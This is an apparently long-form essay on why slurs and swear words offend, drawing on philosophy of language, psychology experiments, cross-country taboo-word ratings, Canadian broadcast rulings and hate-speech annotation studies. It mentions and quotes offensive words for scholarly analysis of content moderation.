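Elisabeth Camp and Nunberg agree that speakers signal something when they use a slur, but they describe it differently. In *Slurring Perspectives* (2013), Camp argues that slurs present their targets from a perspective that unbigoted listeners want to resist but find hard to dislodge. A perspective here is a disposition to think about a group in certain ways, and it need not include any specific belief or feeling.

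Nunberg finds that explanation too vague to distinguish the many slurs for a single group, and argues that a speaker who uses a slur is primarily expressing allegiance to other people. For example, a speaker can use "shiksa", a word some Jews use for a non-Jewish woman, without having any particular opinion of non-Jewish women, but not without identifying with Jews. A white person who uses the n-word speaks as a member of a group of white people with a history. Nunberg thinks this explains both the word's explosive effect on its targets and the sense of complicity that other listeners can feel.

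Nunberg also has a good objection to Bolinger. Some slurs have no neutral equivalent, because they lump together peoples whom no polite word groups together. And if "German" dropped out of English, "kraut" would presumably not become polite. Bolinger answers that in a language with no neutral word, the offense comes from something else, such as the listener's knowledge that everyone in that community despises the group. That may be right, but it means that the choice of a slur over a neutral word cannot explain every case.

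Some people use these words with apparently sincere respect, which is another difficulty for accounts of this kind. When Washington's football team was still the Redskins, its president said the name honored Native Americans, while opponents considered it demeaning. Nunberg, an expert witness for the Native Americans who challenged the team's trademark, thinks the two sides disagreed about how to interpret a history that both knew largely from Westerns. Neither side claimed that the word had two meanings. If Nunberg is right, the fans' good intentions were real but did not determine what they conveyed.

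Bolinger distinguishes warranted offense from rational offense, which is useful when a remark's effect doesn't match the speaker's intention. Offense is warranted if the remark morally justifies it, and rational if the listener's evidence justifies it. If a foreign student repeats a slur without knowing what it is, offense isn't warranted, but a stranger who overhears can reasonably take offense. How much offense is rational depends on how bad the associated attitude is and how confident the listener can be that the speaker endorsed it. That confidence depends on whether the speaker chose the word freely, whether they knew its associations, and whether it really has those associations.

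A word list reflects only a word's associations, so a filter based on one blocks a foreign student who uses a slur by mistake, or a victim quoting an attacker, just as it blocks the attacker. A stranger who learns that the student made a mistake will usually stop blaming them, but a removed post stays down unless somebody appeals.

### What experiments find

Henry, Butler and Brandt (2014), in *The influence of target group status on the perception of the offensiveness*, tested whether people judge slurs more harshly when the target group has low status. They asked more than 200 college students to think of the most offensive word they could for each of 15 groups, then rate the words on an 11-point scale and the groups' status in American society on a 9-point scale (*What else can you expect from a Crappo?*, The Psychologist, 2014).

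Men, straight people, European Americans and highly intelligent people had an average status of around 8.5, and the words for them scored between 3 and 6 for offensiveness. Black, gay, Latino, Arab American, obese, mentally ill and mentally disabled people all had an average status below 5, and the words for them scored between 7 and 9. However, not all the words for the high-status groups were slurs. "Dickhead", one of the words for men, insults a man for how he behaves, not for being a man. Part of the gap in offensiveness may therefore reflect the difference between slurs and ordinary insults.

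The researchers avoided this problem in their other study by inventing a slur. More than 250 people read about "creative developers" at an imaginary company. In one version these workers had high pay, three-day weekends and a lot of influence, and in the other they had low pay, no benefits and no influence. Participants imagined a colleague saying about one of these workers, "What else can you expect from a crappo?", a blend of "creative" and "poser". They rated the word as significantly more offensive when the group had low status. They also expected the low-status target to feel angrier and more insulted, and this expectation accounted for at least part of the difference in ratings.

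This is hard to explain under prohibitionism, since nobody had banned "crappo". It also suggests that one slur can be worse than another without a long history of persecution behind it. But participants read in the story that the word was derogatory, and people may judge an invented word in an imaginary office differently from one they have known since childhood.

*Referencing Race = Racist?* reports three studies, with 943 participants in total, in which members of the majority group judged racial slurs and "combination terms", phrases that, like slurs, both describe the target and express negative emotion toward them. The participants did not perceive the two as significantly different. If abusers can achieve the same effect with words that no list contains, blocking slurs will stop only those who don't bother to rephrase. The results don't establish that the two are equally bad, though,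 because the studies could have missed a real difference and people whom the terms target might have answered differently.

Speaker and setting also matter. *Out of bounds* (O'Dea, Miller and colleagues, 2015) reports two studies in which White observers judged White people who used the n-word, or its variant ending in -a, toward Black people. The observers found both forms less offensive between friends than between strangers, and the variant less offensive than the original. Their ratings also depended on whether they believed it is acceptable to express prejudice. Because all the observers were White, the results are little evidence of whether Black people also find the words less offensive from White friends.

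White people react positively on average when a Black person addresses them with the same word, according to PsyPost's *White individuals on average react positively to a Black person* (2020), which reports on later research by Conor O'Dea. This fits the idea that people respond to what the choice of word signals, which in this case may well be friendliness. The finding is hard to reconcile with a ban on every use.

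Reports of other people's slurs are perhaps the best test of prohibitionism, the view that the word itself is the offense. If that view is right, "Anna said that Henrik is a kraut" should be as bad as "Henrik is a kraut". In *How bad is it to report a slur?*, Bianchi, Cepollaro and Sulpizio (2019) found that reporting makes both slurs and other insults less offensive, which they take as evidence against prohibitionism. Participants rated slurs as more offensive than other insults when they saw the words in isolation. The gap was smaller in sentences of the form "X is a P", where slurs were less offensive than in isolation and other insults were more offensive. Ratings of isolated words, such as those in the broadcasting surveys, may therefore exaggerate how much worse slurs are than other insults in actual use.

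*Slurs in quarantine* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with Italian slurs and insults, compared several ways of reporting what someone said. Each reduced the offense, but none removed it. For slurs, though not for other insults, putting the speaker's exact words in quotation marks was less offensive than paraphrasing with the slur left in. The researchers suggest that writers use the marks to distance themselves from the word.

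The offense that remains when a slur is reported is a problem for the other accounts too. If only the speaker's allegiance matters, an honest report of somebody else's slur should be completely inoffensive. Bolinger could say that readers were not sure the reporter had to repeat the word, or that a report reminds them of the original insult. The word's form may also have some effect of its own. The experiments do not show which explanation is right, but a policy that treats a reported slur as less serious than a direct one, but still offensive, would match how people react.

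The evidence on reclaimed use is also mixed. Hudson, Kurdi and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Attitudes Evoked by a Singular American Slur*, ran five experiments with a total of 3,226 participants, using a test that measures how quickly people sort words. Participants heard words such as the n-word or "Black" and saw words such as "angel" or "awful". If they are faster when the n-word shares a response with bad words than when it shares one with good words, it has negative associations for them. (Psychologists disagree about exactly what such scores mean.)

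Black and White Americans both had strongly negative associations with the n-word and its variant, compared with acceptable terms such as "African American". After the researchers adjusted for general attitudes to race, Black Americans who deliberately reclaim the word were about as negative toward it as White Americans. Participants found the variant less negative than the original, and Black participants distinguished more sharply between them. But even those who reclaim the variant had more negative associations with it than with the word "Black".

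Reclaiming a word seems to soften its associations without erasing them, which fits Antony's observation that reclaimed words still give offense when people use them as slurs. Hudson and colleagues cite two American cases in which Black supervisors directed the n-word's variant at Black employees. In both, the court held that the word was still hurtful despite the supervisor's race, and that this was racial harassment. An exemption for members of the target group would therefore be too simple, even if a filter could tell who they were.

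### Offense is not harm

Most of these experiments measured offense, usually by asking bystanders to rate a remark, rather than harm. Harm is a setback to someone's interests, such as losing a job, being afraid to go out or suffering violence. The two often go together, but either can occur alone. A listener who winces at "fuck" on the radio is offended but probably no worse off an hour later. Landlords who use a slur in private while agreeing not to rent to its targets may offend nobody in the room, but they harm the people they refuse to house.

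Liu (2021), in *The Derogatory Force and the Offensiveness of Slurs*, gives a real example of derogation without offense. In Boston slang, some people have used "Monday" as a code word to derogate Black people without their noticing. Survey respondents would not find "Monday" offensive, and no word list could include it.

The experiment with "crappo" addresses harm more directly, because participants estimated how hurt the target would feel, but they were guessing. The New Zealand survey gives reason to be careful with such guesses, since Māori rated a slur for Māori no more harshly than Europeans did. Even targets who hardly mind a slur can be harmed if it makes others look down on them.

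Even a perfect ranking of how offensive people find words might not show how wrong it is to use them. *A non-ideal approach to slurs* summarizes the philosopher Robin Jeshion's view that a slur is wrong because it expresses contempt, and that all slurs dehumanize their targets to the same degree. On that view, a slur that scores 40% in a survey could be as wrong as one that scores 70%. This is hard to accept for slurs like "kraut", whose targets now have little to fear from it, but it is a fair reason not to treat survey scores as a measure of how wrong a slur is.

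Enock and Over, psychologists at the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York, studied harm more directly. In two preregistered studies, participants read descriptions of a political group they had never heard of. Those who read descriptions containing animalistic slurs, which liken people to dangerous or disgusting animals, were more willing to endorse harming the group. Endorsing harm in a questionnaire is very different from committing it, but the finding concerns how readers would treat other people, not just how they feel about a word. A word list can do little to prevent this effect, because banning "rats" would also block posts about pest control.

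## How much does the ranking change between languages and countries?

Most research on offensive words has studied English, so it can't show whether speakers of other languages also judge slurs worse than swear words. *Taboo language across the globe* (Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 languages in 17 countries. It found slurs and sexual words near the top of the ranking almost everywhere, but which of the two dominates depends on the country.

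### How the researchers collected and ranked the words

In their first study, the researchers asked 1,046 people to write down every taboo word or phrase they could think of, because translating an English list into Thai, for example, would miss taboo words that only Thai speakers have. They set no time limit and asked participants not to censor themselves. Eighteen laboratories took part, each with at least 40 participants, all native speakers living in the country concerned. Their languages ranged from English and Mandarin to Slovenian and Setswana.

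Jon Andoni Duñabeitia, one of the researchers, reports in Scroll.in's *Swearing, insults and hate speech* that Germans listed 53 words on average, Dutch speakers in Belgium about 30, and people in Spain and the United Kingdom fewer than 16. These differences may have as much to do with the participants' patience as with their languages.

Equivalents of the c-word were among the ten most common answers in all 18 samples, and equivalents of "bitch" in almost all. The n-word, the anti-gay f-slur, "fuck" and "shit" each made the top ten in about half of the samples. Duñabeitia notes that racial slurs made the top ten in Dutch, English, French, German and Italian, but not in Spanish.

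A second study collected ratings, because the first word that comes to mind is not necessarily the worst. Each laboratory kept the words that at least 3% of its participants had produced, up to 252, and added half as many ordinary words. For each of six qualities, 455 people aged 18 to 40, only about 25 per laboratory, then rated the words of their own language.

Raters saw six words at a time and picked, for example, the most and least offensive. These two choices give the order of nine of the 15 possible pairs. Each word appeared in 30 different sets of six. An algorithm turned the choices into a score from 0, for a word that raters always picked as the least offensive, to 1, for a word they always picked as the most offensive.

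The method produces reliable rankings, but its scores can only be compared within one language's list. A Thai word that scores 0.8 isn't necessarily worse than an Italian word that scores 0.7. The scores also don't measure whether Thais mind bad language more than Italians do, or whether one group is stricter about every word, as women were in New Zealand. Sulpizio and colleagues found that men and women ranked the words similarly, but women could still have been stricter about all of them.

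Two of the six qualities were offensiveness, meaning how offensive the rater personally finds a word, and tabooness, meaning how unacceptable it is in most social situations. The average correlation between them was 0.71, where 1 would mean that either rating perfectly predicted the other. The English words with the largest gap between the two ratings were "sex" and "vagina", which offend hardly anyone but are inappropriate in some settings. A filter for a school website should probably follow tabooness, and one meant to stop harassment should give more weight to offensiveness.

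In every language, taboo words were mostly very unpleasant, highly arousing (they provoke strong excitement) and rare in writing. To test how general this pattern is, the researchers left out each of the 18 samples in turn, fitted a statistical model to the other 17, and used it to separate taboo from ordinary words in the one left out. Its accuracy ranged from 75% in Setswana to 93% in British English. Always guessing "taboo" would have been right about two-thirds of the time. However, the model needed ratings from native speakers as input, so it can't replace asking them.

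Counting words on websites can't replace asking people. The number of people who named a taboo word had almost no correlation with how often it appears in web text. People know these words but rarely put them in public writing. Sulpizio and colleagues point out that this is a problem for language models, which need many examples of a word to learn how people use it.

### Where taboo words come from

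Among the 20 most taboo and 20 most offensive words in each sample, sexual words dominated in China, Thailand, Singapore, Serbia, Slovenia, Chile and Spain. Slurs were very prominent in the English-speaking countries and in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Slovenia. Racial slurs therefore rank high in many countries, as they do in the British and New Zealand surveys, but not in all.

Many of the sexual words at the top refer to rape, child abuse or incest, or insult the listener's mother, so their rank doesn't show that Spaniards or Thais consider "fuck" worse than a slur. Nearly all of these words concern women. Participants also produced versions about fathers and male genitals, but none reached the top 20.

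The slurs vary with local history. Slurs for Black and Jewish people appeared in many samples, while slurs for Mexicans appeared in the United States, for Pakistanis in Britain and for Arabs in Belgium. Insults about disability were among the worst words in most languages. Non-sexual insults also target family members. "May your whole family die" or a similar phrase ranked among the worst expressions in Australia, Belgium, Spain and Cantonese-speaking China. "Nazi" ranked among the worst in Germany, France, Italy and the United States.

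Bad language often refers to animals or excrement, but the worst words rarely do. The instructions gave "donkey" as an example of a taboo word, but hardly anyone wrote it down. "Shit" was among the ten most common answers in English and Italian but not in French, Dutch, Spanish or German.

Dutch speakers in the Netherlands also swear with diseases. The linguist Marten van der Meulen told The World (2020) that someone who stubs a toe might say *kanker* (cancer) or *tering* (tuberculosis), and that people had begun to use "corona" the same way. *Optyfen*, roughly "typhus off", means "get lost". The use of these words varies by city. When researchers mapped some 200,000 tweets, *tering* was the second most common swear word in The Hague, and typhoid appeared as a swear word in Groningen and Zwolle, according to DutchNews.nl (2015). In most of the 20 cities, though, the most common swear word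 was *kut*, a word for the female genitals.

What a culture fears may explain where some of its swear words came from, but it is a poor guide to how bad they are now. Atlas Obscura's *The Wide World of Disease-Based Dutch Profanity* gives the popular explanation that cultures swear with what they fear: sex in puritanical America, the Church in Quebec and illness in the Netherlands. But Dutch people still swear with the word for tuberculosis, though few of them now have much reason to fear the disease.

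A filter designer who translated an English word list into Dutch would miss these words. But adding *kanker* to the list would block patients discussing their treatment, because it is also the ordinary Dutch word for cancer.

### Where religion makes a word worse, and where it no longer does

French speakers in Quebec swear mainly with words for objects used in Catholic churches, though they no longer intend any blasphemy. Their strongest swear words include *tabarnac*, from the tabernacle where consecrated bread is kept, *câlice*, from the chalice, and *hostie*, the communion wafer. Bässler (2008), in *Du tabou à la grammaire*, recorded everyday conversations in the province and found that speakers use these words to stress a point, show surprise or interrupt. The words can also serve as nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

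Quebec's religious swear words outlasted the dominance of the Catholic Church, which ended in the 1960s when people abruptly stopped attending. WWRN's *In French-Speaking Canada, the Sacred Is Also Profane*, a copy of a 2006 *Washington Post* report, quotes a local expert who thinks young people often don't know what their swear words refer to. The words could still offend, though. According to HNN's copy of the same report, no newspaper there would have quoted a man who shouted "tabernacle!" when a car splashed him.

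Bässler notes that the swear words are pronounced differently from the church words. They are often spelled differently too, so a list can include *tabarnac* and leave out *tabernacle*. But *câlice* and *calice* differ only by an accent, which people often leave out. A filter that ignored accents to catch altered spellings would treat a parish newsletter about a new chalice as swearing.

Italy was the only country in the international ratings where blasphemies were among the 20 worst expressions. An Italian writing for TermCoord, the European Parliament's terminology unit, says most swearing in Italy is fairly well tolerated, even on television, but considers *bestemmia*, an offense against God or the Virgin Mary, extremely strong.

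Catholicism alone can't explain this, since Spain, Chile and Slovenia also have Catholic traditions but no blasphemies in their top 20. Sulpizio and colleagues connect the general absence of blasphemy with a long decline in the force of religious swearing. However, their instructions gave examples of slurs and insults but not of blasphemies, which may have kept blasphemies from coming to mind. They also had no samples from Muslim-majority countries or from India, so they have little evidence of how severely much of the religious world judges blasphemy.

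Religion can also affect how much people swear. In the Dutch tweets, people swore least in Middelburg, a town in the country's Protestant Bible belt. That fits the New Zealand finding that Christians object to swearing more than others do. However, a single town is weak evidence.

### One language in several countries

Comparing countries that share a language helps to separate the effects of culture from those of vocabulary. Five of the 18 samples came from English-speaking countries, and participants in those countries agreed a good deal about the words they had in common. Between any two of the five countries, the correlation was above 0.70 for offensiveness ratings and above 0.65 for tabooness ratings. Some of the remaining disagreement is noise, because even ratings from two random halves of the same sample did not match perfectly. But these figures leave out words that only one of the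 two countries produced, so they probably overstate how far the countries agree about bad language as a whole.

Slurs were prominent among the worst English words in both Canada and Singapore, but sexual words dominated in Singapore, as they did in China and Thailand. This difference looks cultural, although most Singaporeans also speak another language, such as Mandarin or Malay, and may have carried some of its taboos into English.

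Differences over single words are easier to interpret. People in all five countries considered the n-word extremely offensive, but the British considered it less taboo than the others did. "Dick" was about equally taboo everywhere, but its offensiveness varied a lot. Americans rated the r-word as more offensive but less taboo than Canadians and Australians did. Ratings of Spanish words vary in the same way. A common slur for gay men is about equally taboo in Spain and Chile but more offensive in Spain, while *puto*, literally a male prostitute, is more offensive in Chile.

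### One word with two verdicts

Canada also allows the reverse comparison, between two languages in one country. The Canadian Broadcast Standards Council (CBSC) rules on complaints against private broadcasters under a code that bars "unduly coarse and offensive language" from radio. The CBSC limits "fuck" to the late evening on English-language stations. It used to find French-language stations in breach for airing the word during the day, and did so repeatedly between 2005 and 2015.

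In 2016 the council changed its mind in a case about a French-language television program. It reasoned that the word isn't as vulgar in French as in English and that language evolves. A French-language program may now include the word in the daytime if it is used infrequently and not to insult or attack a person or group. The council relied on its own judgment of French usage, not on a survey.

The CBSC applied the new test to a Montreal radio station in 2017, as its *English F-Word Does Not Have the Same Offensive Connotation in French Programming* (2017) explains. The station had broadcast two clips in English on different afternoons, one of Madonna saying "fuck you" to critics of the Women's March on Washington and one of Green Day's singer swearing at a concert. The council allowed both. In 2018 it set a limit on frequency, finding that a French-language talk show had breached the code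 by airing "fuck" 23 times in an hour and a half. It accepted two uses of *je suis fucké* ("I'm fucked up") in another episode.

In the hardest case, from 2022, an English-speaking mother complained that CHXX-FM, a French-language station in Quebec City, was playing uncensored English songs while her young children were in the car. She accepted that the word was milder in French but pointed out that the songs were in English. The council replied that the station's main language was French and that treating every English song as a separate program would make the policy very difficult to manage.

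It therefore allowed Lil Nas X's "That's What I Want", which contains "fucking" twice, and a song by Ariana Grande and Kid Cudi. It also allowed a French song with five uses of "fuck" and one *ostie* (a form of *hostie*). But it found that a station had committed a breach by playing Gayle's "abcdefu", which tells an ex-boyfriend's mother, sister and friends to fuck off and contains the word nine times. CBSC's *F-Word in English Songs on French Stations is Sometimes Acceptable* (2022) gives repetition and insult as the two exceptions to the daytime tolerance. The station had to announce the decision on air three times.

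The council has not applied the exception for insults consistently. In 2017 it accepted Madonna's remark because the remark did not insult any particular individual, but in 2022 it held that an insult counts even if the target is hypothetical or unidentified. By the 2022 standard, Madonna's critics should probably have counted as targets. The council also allowed the clip because the speech was of public interest and the hosts were discussing it.

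It has also relaxed its view of Quebec's own swear words. It used to treat daytime uses of *ostie* and *tabarnac* as breaches, but in 2018 it accepted a host's single use of *on s'en calice*, roughly "we don't give a damn", because the phrase had become part of everyday speech and had no religious meaning.

An English word list applied to French posts would therefore block a word that Canadian stations may play on a morning show. Checking the language of each post would not reproduce the council's policy either, because the council considers the language of the station, not the song. The equivalent for a website would be to set the rule by the community where a post appears.

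"Fuck" may also be milder when it is used in other languages. In Taiwan, the actress Ying-Hsuan Hsieh was accepting an award in Mandarin on live television when she realized she had thanked the wrong production team and exclaimed "fuck" in English. She later apologized to parents, but most of the public comments supported her, according to a study by Hsi-Yao Su quoted in languagehat's *Global Swearword, Local Ideologies* (2026). Su found that people variously heard the word as vulgar, authentic or cosmopolitan. A Mandarin swear word would probably not have sounded cosmopolitan, though viewers may have supported her simply because they sympathized with her embarrassing mistake.

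### Swearing in a second language

The mother in Quebec City was right that the songs were in English. A better defense of the ruling is that most of the station's listeners speak French as their first language, and people often feel swear words less strongly in a second language. Harris and colleagues measured this by recording the skin's electrical response, which rises with emotional arousal. *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity* reports that Turkish speakers who also knew English responded more strongly to taboo words in Turkish.

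The usual explanation is that children learn taboo words in emotional situations. They whisper them to friends or get into trouble for saying them, whereas a student of a foreign language may only read in a textbook that a word is rude. But poor command of the second language could also explain the difference.

Sendek, Herzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Social acquisition context matters*, tried to rule this out by comparing two varieties of one language. They recorded the brain activity of 23 American students who were deciding whether strings of letters were real words. A late response that researchers associate with emotion was larger for American taboo words than for any other kind, including British taboo words. Yet Americans in a separate survey recognized the British words as rude, rating them 4.2 out of 9 for tabooness, compared with 5.9 for the American ones and 1.7 for neutral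 words. They also understood the British words less well, so unfamiliarity may still account for part of the result.

*Neurocognitive mechanisms of emotional interference in native and foreign languages* describes the wider evidence for this effect as inconsistent, with some studies finding no difference between the two languages. How people have used a language also matters. Sendek and colleagues cite research in which people who spoke a second language with a romantic partner described it as their most emotional language.

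People may also write differently in a second language. Gawinkowska, Paradowski and Bilewicz (2013), in *Second Language as an Exemptor from Sociocultural Norms*, gave 61 Polish students with advanced English an offensive text to translate. Some translated from Polish into English and the others from English into Polish, and none knew the purpose of the task. The students later rated the original words and their own translations from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (very offensive).

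Slurs against social and ethnic groups became harsher when translated from Polish into English, rising from an average of 2.43 to 2.79. They became milder when translated from English into Polish, falling from 2.87 to 2.12. Ordinary swear words did not change significantly in either direction. The researchers conclude that using a foreign language frees people from the social rules of their own language, and that the effect is strongest for slurs because the rules against them are strictest.

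That is plausible, but the English slurs scored higher than the Polish ones whichever language the students started from. English slurs may be harsher, or Polish students may only perceive them that way. Repeating the experiment with English speakers who had learned Polish would help show which.

Translation changed how severe the slurs were, which is a problem for companies that write a moderation policy in one language and translate its examples. A Polish translator might soften the slurs in an English policy, and moderators would learn to remove milder words than its writers intended. Someone who applies a list in a second language may also know that a word is taboo without feeling how bad it is. In the survey by Sendek and colleagues, British raters considered the British and American words about equally taboo, while Americans thought the British ones clearly milder.

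Native speakers who live in the country are therefore better placed to write a list and judge how severe each word is. Sulpizio and colleagues also recommend identifying the words separately for each language community. A list of dictionary words still won't be enough. A study of 1.7 billion words of online text from 20 English-speaking regions, described in Monash Lens' *201 ways to say 'f\*ck'*, found 597 forms of swear words, including "4rseholes" and "wtf".

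Some companies already keep separate word data for many languages. In *I Dumped Apple's Fucking Word List* (2026), the programmer Helge Sverre extracted the labels for 15 languages from the dictionary in Apple's Mac operating system. Sverre found that the dictionary can mark a word as vulgar, offensive or sensitive and separately give it topics such as sex, religion or politics. With labels like these, a filter could treat a religious swear word strictly in Italian and leniently in Quebec French, if the dictionary distinguished Quebec French from the French of France.

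## Why do annotators disagree, and what does a label then mean?

Someone at Apple decided which words in its dictionary count as vulgar, and the list doesn't show which decisions were close. The labels used to train and test classifiers have the same drawback, although several annotators usually contribute to each one. They often disagree even when they all read carefully. A label therefore shows only how most people in one group answered a developer's question, and a different group or question might have produced a different label.

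### How several answers become one label

A developer who wants labeled texts writes instructions and recruits annotators, often through websites that pay people for small online tasks. Several annotators, usually three or five, judge each text, and their most common answer becomes the label. For example, *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) gave annotators definitions and examples of hate speech, then asked them to mark each post "hate", "non-hate" or "I don't know". The study collected five definite answers per post from each of five countries and used the majority answer in each country as the post's label for that country.

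A majority vote discards the size of the majority, so a text that three out of five people found hateful gets the same label as one that all five did. It also leaves out who disagreed, which matters if those people have something in common.

Suppose a developer recruits 80% of the annotators from a country where 30% of people find a text offensive, and 20% from a country where 80% do. Then 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40% of the annotators object, so the majority label is "not offensive". A classifier trained on this label learns to leave the text up everywhere, including in the country where 80% of people object. If opinions were the same but the developer had recruited equally from both countries, 55% of the annotators would have objected and the label would have been "offensive".

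With a small panel, the label depends partly on luck. If the developer picks five annotators at random from the original pool, at least three of them will object about 32% of the time. Two developers who follow the same procedure could easily end up with opposite labels.

Annotators often disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a widely used collection of social media posts that annotators sorted into hate speech, offensive and normal. They disagreed about 48.7% of the 15,383 posts used for training. Among the test posts, they disagreed about 68% of those labeled offensive, 51% of those labeled hate speech and 36% of those labeled normal. For 43% of the contested test posts, annotators agreed that something was wrong with the post and disagreed only about whether it was hateful or merely offensive.

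Researchers usually summarize such results as inter-annotator agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives 0.46 for HateXplain, a level researchers conventionally call moderate.

### Do people in different countries give different answers?

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* with 4,309 people in 21 countries, all of whom said they read and wrote English well. Participants rated English social media comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", evidently scored from 0 to 4. Each person rated 40 comments, including five quality checks, and at least three people from each of eight world regions rated each of the 4,554 comments.

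The average score was above 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina and below 0.6 in China. By region, it ranged from 1.19 in the Arab countries to 0.80 in Oceania and in the group that included China. The regional differences remained after the researchers accounted for age, gender and social status. The Chinese figure is less certain than the others because more than two-thirds of the Chinese participants were between 30 and 50, compared with less than half in every other country. The regional differences also remained when the researchers left China out.

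However, country explained only 2.9% of the variation in scores and region another 0.7%, while differences between individuals explained 39.5%. Knowing that an annotator is Egyptian therefore does little to predict how that person will rate a comment. Nationality can still matter to a developer who hires hundreds of Egyptians, because averaging their ratings largely removes individual quirks but keeps any tendency they share.

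The participants also answered a questionnaire about their moral values. People who cared more about protecting others from harm, or about bodily and spiritual purity, tended to rate comments as more offensive. The effects were small. Someone who scored a point above their country's average on the five-point scale for care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes the study that produced these results, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The number of participants, the countries, the number of comments and the moral questionnaire all match, and D3CODE is the name of the resulting dataset.

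In the second paper, regions disagreed most about comments that mention a religion, a sexual orientation or transgender people. Averages can show only that one country is stricter than another, but some of these comments suggest that regions also rank offenses differently. Most Arab and North American raters found a comment that condemned same-sex marriage and abortion as against God's law offensive, but not one that taunted Trump supporters for defending a "child predator Christian". In Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa, the majorities were reversed. But the researchers picked these examples because they divided the regions most, and a region's majority on one comment may come from only three people.

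People probably disagree less about ordinary text than about these comments, because for half of the collection the researchers favored comments that earlier annotators had found borderline. Agreement within each region was also very low, between 0.09 and 0.14.

Lee and colleagues compared how annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labeled 1,580 posts. The majority label was the same in all five countries for only 56% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often (84%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74%).

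Some of that disagreement would have occurred without any cultural difference, because panels of five are small. To measure this, the researchers repeatedly drew two random panels of five from the 25 answers to each post, ignoring nationality. The random panels agreed 81% of the time, compared with an average of 79% for pairs of countries. The difference is too large to be chance, but it is only about two percentage points. Culture clearly matters for Singapore and South Africa, but for most pairs of countries panel size matters more.

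Newer research also finds that group membership explains little of the disagreement. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed D3CODE and two other collections. No single trait, such as age, gender or region, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labeled the same text. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

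*Who and What?* (2026) compares a hate speech dataset with an offensive language dataset and finds that no annotator trait affected labels by itself in both. Two combinations of an annotator trait and a text feature had an effect in both. In one, hateful or vulgar words affected labels more strongly the older the annotators were. Older annotators may therefore be a poor choice for judging posts that are hostile but politely worded, although the paper raises this only as a question.

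### Beliefs about race, swearing and dialect

Beliefs predict some labels much better than nationality does. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts contained swear words but insulted nobody, such as "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt". Five expressed prejudice against Black people without using slurs or swear words. The other five were harmless posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The participants then answered questions about their politics and attitudes.

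The table shows how strongly some of these attitudes correlated with the ratings. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that the attitude predicted the ratings perfectly, and a negative number means that people who held the attitude more strongly tended to give lower ratings.

| Attitude | Anti-Black posts, rated offensive | Swearing, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | No significant link |
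| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | No significant link |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 |
| Respect for tradition | −0.21 | 0.25 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | 0.11 |

Conservative and traditionalist annotators objected less than others to the racist posts and more to the swearing, so a developer who recruits mostly one kind of annotator changes the order in which a classifier ranks offenses. The correlations for swearing are weak, though. Respect for tradition accounts for only about 6% of the variation in those ratings, while racist beliefs account for about a quarter of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts.

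Black participants rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5). The two groups' ratings of the posts in African American English did not differ significantly, which surprised the researchers.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 real posts, some of which contained slurs. Conservative participants rated posts in African American English as somewhat more offensive and more racist than other participants did. The gap in racism ratings was larger when the posts contained the variant of the n-word ending in -a. Some participants may have treated any reference to race as racist, or not known that Black speakers use the word among themselves. Both studies covered only Americans. The first had only five posts of each kind, so the exact figures could easily change with different posts.

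An earlier experiment tested whether more information about a writer changes how annotators judge a post. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had noticed that annotators in two widely used collections labeled tweets in African American English offensive or abusive unusually often. Classifiers learned the same habit. One of them wrongly marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white Americans. (Filters of this kind can also remove the dialect from training data.)

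The researchers then collected new ratings for 1,351 tweets. One set of annotators saw only the tweet. A second set also saw the dialect a computer program had detected, and a third was told to consider the writer's likely race. Annotators who saw only the tweet answered that a tweet in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. The rate was 33.1% among those who also saw the dialect and 30.1% among those told to consider race.

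The wording was the same each time, so the original labels partly reflected annotators' assumptions about the writer. The experiment doesn't show that the new ratings were more accurate. Some annotators may have understood the tweets better, while others may only have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced, a possibility the researchers raise. Three-quarters of the annotators were white. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that information about race can encourage annotators' prejudices instead of suppressing them.

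### Telling the causes of disagreement apart

Annotators may disagree because one was bored or because they have different values, and the split vote looks the same either way. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They conclude that problems that look similar often need different fixes. They also note that high agreement doesn't prove the labels are good, since annotators can all misread an instruction in the same way.

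Reading the disputed texts afterward is an unreliable way to find out why annotators disagreed. Lee and colleagues tried it with 400 posts on which annotators from different countries had disagreed. They attributed 44% of the disagreements to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 38% to subjectivity, including personal bias and different attitudes to swearing. But the two researchers who sorted the posts initially agreed with each other only moderately (0.56), about as well as annotators agree on hate speech. It is better to build checks into the annotation task from the start.

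Carelessness is the easiest cause to detect. A developer can mix in texts with obvious answers, and can show annotators the same text weeks later to see whether they repeat their answer. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) used both checks on nine people who labeled YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic for sexism. Each annotator got at least 95% of the obvious cases right, and on average they repeated 93% of their earlier answers. But one of the three Moroccans called 33% of the comments sexist and another called 55% sexist, a gap too large for carelessness to plausibly explain.

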